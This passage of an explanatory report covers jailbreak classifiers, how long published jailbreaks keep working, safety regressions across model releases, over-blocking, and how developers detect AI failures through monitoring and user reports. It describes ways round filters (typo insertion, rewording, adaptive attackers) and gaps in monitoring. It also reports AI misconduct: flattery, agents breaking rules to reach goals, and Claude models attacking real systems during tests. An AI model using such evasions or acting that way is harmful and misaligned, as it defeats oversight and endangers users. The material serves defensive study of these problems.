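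Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a jailbreak classifier goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A classifier trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, it missed about 0.3% over the period and wrongly blocked one harmless request in a thousand. Retraining with human labels for all the new data did no better.

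This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so the classifier recognised most new ones and could learn from them. It would probably fail against an entirely new technique. The researchers also built most of their sample from one website's prompts, weighted by users' votes, so the sample only approximates what people typed into chatbots.

To catch new techniques, they built a separate monitor. When a request draws a harmful answer, the monitor separates the technique from the question and tries the technique on ten other forbidden questions. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms than the classifier, but it found some unfamiliar attacks the classifier had missed. A triage team could run the same check on a user's report to learn quickly whether a jailbreak is narrow or universal.

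Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has used an automated repair system in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly written by Sangfor employees, reports how long each step takes. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and gathering evidence. AI models then write roughly 4,000 harmful and harmless examples in about five hours, checking them takes another three, and training the classifier takes six. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the result needs another round of correction, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff do it by hand.

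The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice.

However, these figures exclude the time before the system can begin. Staff first need at least 30 examples of a threat, so one customer's screenshot isn't enough. What counts as a threat also depends on the operator. The six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail include help with gambling and misinformation about territorial sovereignty, and the second is as much a political category as a safety one.

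Ming and colleagues' comparison with an earlier design shows why companies still need reports from people. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that retrains itself when it receives requests unlike those it has seen. In the comparison, the classifier never reacted to two kinds of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary. Sangfor says it learns of such gaps mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices its chatbot helping people gamble.

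### How long published jailbreaks work

In 2023 a jailbreak could still work months after it was published. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT, and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, although the researchers didn't test whether it worked throughout that time.

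Prompts from the largest families had an average success rate of 69% on the March version of GPT-3.5 and 67% on the June version, so months of public sharing had made almost no difference. On the November version, the average was 10%.

OpenAI seemed to have added a defence that recognised the prompts themselves, because the November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with a blocked prompt. The researchers easily evaded this defence by adding typing errors to a tenth of the words in the most effective prompt, which raised its success rate from 48% to 86%. They reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but by the time they submitted the paper, only the research group LMSYS had acknowledged the report.

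Newer models generally resist old jailbreaks better. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on newer models. Some small models seemed safer than large ones only because they couldn't follow the jailbreaks' complicated instructions. Davies reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later.

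0DIN has rerun its catalogue of jailbreaks on successive Claude models, which is the closest thing to a running count of how many still work. By this vendor's figures, most of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 also worked on Opus 4.8, but few worked on the next model, Fable 5, although Hall expected the Fable 5 count to rise once testing resumed. How long a published jailbreak works therefore depends heavily on how much work the developer puts into a particular release.

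Some developers do much less. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a jailbreak posted on social media for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro, with a success rate of 100%. The researchers ran the test through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that one AI app was still vulnerable to a known technique for leaking training data, similar to the one behind the 2023 ChatGPT leak.

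The weakness behind a prompt may remain after a developer blocks it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) expected exact copies of well-known prompts to do badly because companies patch them, so they rebuilt the public methods in new wording. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of these methods on each of four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous subjects. They found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With 500 combinations chosen by experts, the totals rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, and stayed at zero for the other two.

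So rewording doesn't defeat every defence. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on the request, the model's reasoning and the answer, so that if an attack gets past one, another may still catch it. They deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are now the main problem for the best-defended models.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of attack. Fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and in 0.04% against Fable 5. An automated attacker that revised its approach based on the model's answers succeeded on 8.5% of forbidden requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5. A developer can therefore block nearly every prompt in a public collection and still be vulnerable to someone who keeps trying new approaches.

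### When the next model is worse

A new model can also be more vulnerable than the one it replaces. Franco later tested Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, with two of the same attack methods and the same 7,826 forbidden requests. The attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time, compared with 2.7% for Fable 5 and 5.8% for the older Opus 4.8. The biggest change was in a method that rephrases the request persuasively and makes one attempt. Its success rate rose from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so some of the rise may come from a stronger attacker. The requests ranged from harassment to market manipulation, so the overall success rates are also weak evidence of how well the models resist misuse for weapons or hacking.

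Google's Gemma models, which anyone can download, show a similar pattern. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that automated attacks succeeded 19% of the time on Gemma 2, 34% on Gemma 3 and 12% on Gemma 4. These differences are tentative because there were only three runs per model. But only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another.

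This suggests that when a model gets worse, it usually has new weaknesses, and few of the old prompts have started working again. Users may not see the difference, because in either case a chatbot that had stopped giving some kind of dangerous advice starts giving it again. A developer that only replays old jailbreaks will miss most of these failures. Improvement in one subject can also hide decline in others. Timm and colleagues' experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in every other subject.

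Failures that don't involve an attacker can return too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether AI agents break rules to reach a goal. In the same 40 scenarios, five of nine newer models misbehaved less often than their predecessors and four misbehaved more often.

Sangfor's system guards against this by training a fresh classifier at each update on examples kept from every earlier threat. It blocks the release if the score on any old threat has fallen by more than five points out of 100. The score on the first threat was 96.7 just after that repair and 96.2 five updates later. Chatbot developers could similarly turn each confirmed failure that users report into a permanent test for later models. Such tests are harder to write for flattery than for a forbidden request, but OpenAI had none for flattery when it released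 the GPT-4o update.

### Blocking too much

Stricter classifiers block more attacks but also more harmless requests. In a hypothetical case, a coding assistant receives 10 million harmless requests a day and 100 that use a certain jailbreak. A new classifier stops 99 of the 100 but also blocks another 0.1% of the harmless requests, or 10,000 a day. That may be worth it if the jailbreak helps people attack power grids, but hardly if it makes the assistant swear.

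Anthropic accepted a more extreme trade-off in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people who wanted help understanding their symptoms or lab results, but argued that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

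On 7 August, more than eight weeks after the release, the company announced a new classifier that cut these diversions by about 85%. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier allows, consulting experts inside and outside the company, producing new training data and checking that the classifier still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic had tightened its cybersecurity classifier within 18 days of the government's order. Loosening a filter is harder, because the developer has to make sure it doesn't let something dangerous through. But users who are refused an answer also have much less influence than a government that can take the model offline.

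A fix doesn't have to increase wrongful refusals. In a test of role-play, one update to Sangfor's classifier cut the share of harmless requests it blocked from 67% to 1.7%, and it still caught almost 98% of the harmful ones. The training data included harmless requests written to resemble dangerous ones, which taught the classifier that role-play alone isn't dangerous. Users who complain about a wrongful refusal can supply real examples of the same kind if they include the conversation.

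## How much of what users find reaches people who can act?

A complaint can improve a classifier only if it reaches the people who train the classifier. To work out how many do, a developer would need to know how many people encountered a failure, how many noticed it, how many reported it, how many reports reached the right team and how many led to a repair. The last three numbers should be in the developer's own records, and it can estimate the first by searching stored conversations. It can learn how many people noticed only by asking them, because someone who notices a failure and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who never noticed.

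### What developers publish

Most safety figures that developers publish are about users' behaviour rather than the AI's. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals include bans for any breach of its terms, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't say on the page how many bans began with a user's report.

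Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, equal to 3.5% of the bans, and Anthropic reversed its decision in 42,000 cases. If a classifier caused a wrongful ban, the appeal is a user's report of an AI failure, so these figures are a rare case of a developer publishing both how many complaints it received and how many it accepted. But the appeal rate is hard to compare with how often users report bad answers, because people care much more about losing an account, and many of the banned users presumably knew why they were banned.

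Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American charity that runs the CyberTipline. At least 14,632 of these came from software that matched files to known abuse images or recognised new ones. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline for the same six months. Automatic detection finds far more of this material than people report, though a user uploading an illegal image isn't a failure of the model.

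According to the European Commission, EU rules require companies that host content to publish the number of notices they receive from users and from "trusted flaggers", organisations with official status for reporting illegal content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that, in the official spreadsheets, the company sorts notices by the violation the reporter alleged and gives the median time it took to act. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, it takes the median of the narrower categories' medians, regardless of how many notices each contains, so readers can't use that figure as the typical wait.

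Acting on a notice also has a narrow meaning legally. Lawmakers wrote the law with services that host other people's content in mind, so companies count actions such as removing content, warning a user or closing an account. OpenAI could deal with a notice in half an hour, and count it correctly, without anyone telling the team that trains the model. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its website, and the company says the official templates don't always suit a service like Claude.

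In August 2026 ChatGPT came under stricter EU rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users, and OpenAI had four months to comply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. The rules require OpenAI to assess risks to users' physical and mental well-being, which may lead it to publish more about the model's own errors.

Bounties have produced the most complete counts, such as the 113 reports in Anthropic's first jailbreak test. Less is known about the programmes that now run all year. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that more than 100 people a month had been active in its weapons bounty since May 2025, and that it paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It said it had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks found through the bounty or by outside testers, though more slowly than it had hoped, but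 it didn't say how many there were. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty can't publish what they find, because their confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that counted Grok's images, has tested OpenAI's European reporting form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers opened a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin in September 2025. ChatGPT wrote the user fictional suicide notes and a five-day diet plan of about 500 calories a day, sometimes after the researchers said the material was for a presentation. The researchers reported the 20 worst answers through the form, and within two weeks OpenAI had replied to one report, without indicating which.

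OpenAI may have read all 20 reports and acted on some without replying. Twenty reports from one account on one day may have looked like duplicates. So the test is good evidence that reporters don't hear back, which matters if it discourages them from reporting again, but it doesn't measure how many reports reach people who can act. To measure that, the researchers could have asked the same questions a few months later and checked whether the answers had changed.

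### What developers can see for themselves

A developer can look for failures in a hosted model without waiting for reports, because the conversations pass through its own systems. The rare failure from the earlier example occurs in 100 of a chatbot's 100 million daily conversations and gets one thumbs-down every two days. Suppose a classifier checks every conversation, catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It will find 90 cases a day, along with about 100,000 false alarms. That is far more cases than the feedback button finds, but staff would need a second, more careful filter before they could read the flagged conversations.

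Monitoring works best when the user is the one misusing the AI, because that user won't report the misuse through a feedback button. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that its investigators stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuild the malware whenever it was detected. In another, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the year to March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

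OpenAI publishes similar reports. In February 2026 it announced bans on accounts linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how some scammers had used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. A classifier that examines one message at a time can do little about this, since a flirtatious text is harmless by itself.

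Anthropic has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's second Risk Report. For this reason, Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers whose current agreements say it keeps none.

A classifier also finds only what it was built to detect. Anthropic's tool Clio is less limited because it uses Claude to summarise conversations and group similar summaries. Analysts can see how people use the product, and may spot uses nobody had thought of, without reading anyone's chats. But Clio drops very small groups to protect privacy, so it is a poor way to find failures that affect only a few people.

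Anthropic has relied less than it planned on monitoring to find jailbreaks. In May 2025 it said it would run powerful classifiers over past conversations, where they can be slower and more thorough than classifiers that run while a user waits. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this work because the results weren't "actionable enough to prioritize", and it was relying mainly on its bounty program, outside testers and contractors who search criminal forums.

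### When the monitor is off

A monitoring failure doesn't necessarily prompt complaints. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled the biology classifiers for outside contractors, who rate Claude's answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access. The setting also stopped the system from recording conversations that the classifiers would have flagged, so staff had nothing to review. Anthropic later checked the transcripts with another model, read the suspicious ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it said that discovering the failure made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

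In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip about a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, without the biology classifiers. The route had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day.

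Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff and research systems is patchy too. It checks a quarter of the riskier actions by common coding agents, rud.is reports, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which the model uses tools. Random sampling at that rate has an 18% chance of picking at least one request from an incident involving 100. A second filter then selects about 50 cases a week for people to read. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models after incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. All of those incidents were in traffic checked at the 0.2% rate. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

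The table lists some of the failures that developers have disclosed or acknowledged, who noticed each one, and a likely reason the developer's tests, monitoring or users didn't reveal it sooner.

| Failure | Who noticed | Why others missed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users, journalists and staff who watched usage after release | OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and the A/B test rewarded it |
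| Three bugs in Claude, 2025 | Users | Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes in Anthropic's tests |
| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | Users | Tests and employees' own use didn't reproduce it |
| Grok undressing people | The people in the photos, then journalists and regulators | X reviewed complaints one picture at a time |
| Bypass of Fable 5 | Amazon's researchers | Testing before release concentrated on universal jailbreaks |
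| Hacking and fraud with Claude | Anthropic's investigators and automated safeguards | The users were the culprits |
| Contractors' misuse of a key | An outside tip | They worked through a supplier's system |
| Claude's attacks during tests | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | No customer was involved, and monitoring covered little of the traffic |

Users mostly found failures that got in the way of what they wanted, while monitoring caught the ones users wanted to hide. This pattern partly reflects how companies publish. Threat-intelligence reports list what investigators found, and companies tend to write postmortems after the public has complained. Neither would include a failure that no classifier was looking for and that the person harmed didn't recognise.

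### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for its approach of releasing systems to the public in stages and using what it learns from each release to make the next ones safer. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI argued that it can't predict every beneficial or abusive use of its technology, so learning from real use is critical to safety.

Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with a model have about a 1% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, while the chatbot in the earlier example produces such a failure about 100 times a day.

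Real use also changes in ways that testers can't simulate. OpenAI wrote that one of the biggest lessons of the flattery episode was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. More thorough testing of the old uses wouldn't have revealed this. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its release, but Amazon's researchers found their bypass within two days of launch. Amazon isn't an ordinary user, though, and its finding was much narrower than the universal jailbreaks the earlier testers were looking for.

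OpenAI learned about the flattery by exposing everyone who used GPT-4o to it for days, including people seeking advice about their health or families. It has since proposed an optional "alpha" stage in which volunteers try some models first. Volunteers would quickly notice another flattering model. But 100,000 of them, each holding one conversation a day, would encounter a one-in-a-million failure only about once every ten days, and they would probably be more experienced than the people such a failure might hurt. A small trial therefore loses much of the advantage that justifies a public release.

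This argument doesn't depend on users reporting anything, as long as the developer can see failures in its own traffic.

### The case that discovery outruns reporting

The opposing argument is that releasing a model to more people increases discoveries immediately, but people report a discovery only if they dislike it and think it is worth reporting. Criminals and users who like what they found keep their jailbreaks to themselves, and few AI companies say they accept jailbreak reports. The reports that arrive may therefore be mostly about mild failures.

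The evidence is mostly indirect, because nobody can count the reports that people didn't send. The espionage group would never have sent a report, but Anthropic found the group anyway. Private jailbreak markets are more troubling. By February 2026, Anthropic's contractors had found no universal weapons jailbreak in them, but the company conceded that this might mean either that none existed or that the contractors hadn't reached the places where people trade them.

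Anthropic also has an economic argument against the claim. Anyone selling a universal weapons jailbreak would have to avoid buyers who would hand it in for the $45,000 reward, and each extra buyer makes it more likely that one will. The company therefore watches for signs that jailbreaks sell for more than it pays. The argument is fairly persuasive for weapons, although a buyer could collect the reward only by joining a programme with an application process and a confidentiality agreement. It doesn't apply to failures that no bounty covers, such as advice that worsens an eating disorder.

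Someone who reports a flaw may also have exploited it. Anthropic describes a hacker who claimed to have collected ordinary software bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the hacker had also broken into and extorted.

Severe jailbreaks do reach Anthropic, but often from professionals. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Anthropic hopes to build an internal team that outperforms all its bounty participants combined. This weakens both arguments, because some of the worst failures are reported, but by paid testers who could have done the same work before the public had access.

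### What would settle it

Both sides accept that testing misses failures, but they disagree about whether the developer will learn of a severe one before it does much damage. That depends partly on how quickly the damage happens. Anthropic expects that a beginner trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, a developer would have time to find and block a jailbreak after release. The company had predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten, and by February 2026 it knew of none in more than six months. But it can't confidently rule out that a beginner could get a detailed plan in one long session and carry it out without further help.

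Developers could answer the rest of the question with data they already have. After confirming a failure, a developer could search its stored conversations for earlier cases, then publish how many people encountered the failure before the first report and how long that report took to arrive. Anthropic's search of 133 million contractor exchanges shows that this is practical on a large scale. OpenAI's case would be considerably weaker if severe failures went unreported for much longer than mild ones.

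A developer could also check how many of the failures its monitors find were reported by users. Suppose monitoring confirms 200 mild failures and 200 severe ones, and users had reported ten of the mild ones and one of the severe ones. The estimated reporting rates would be 5% for mild failures and 0.5% for severe ones. These estimates would cover only failures that monitors can recognise, so they would leave out cases like the false beliefs that Claude's users rated highly.

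To measure how much of what users find reaches people who can act, researchers would have to ask people directly, or send known failures through the ordinary channels, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did, and then test whether the model still fails. They would need to report many mild and severe failures from separate accounts and leave similar ones unreported for comparison. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a report led to a fix or the next model would have fixed the failure anyway.
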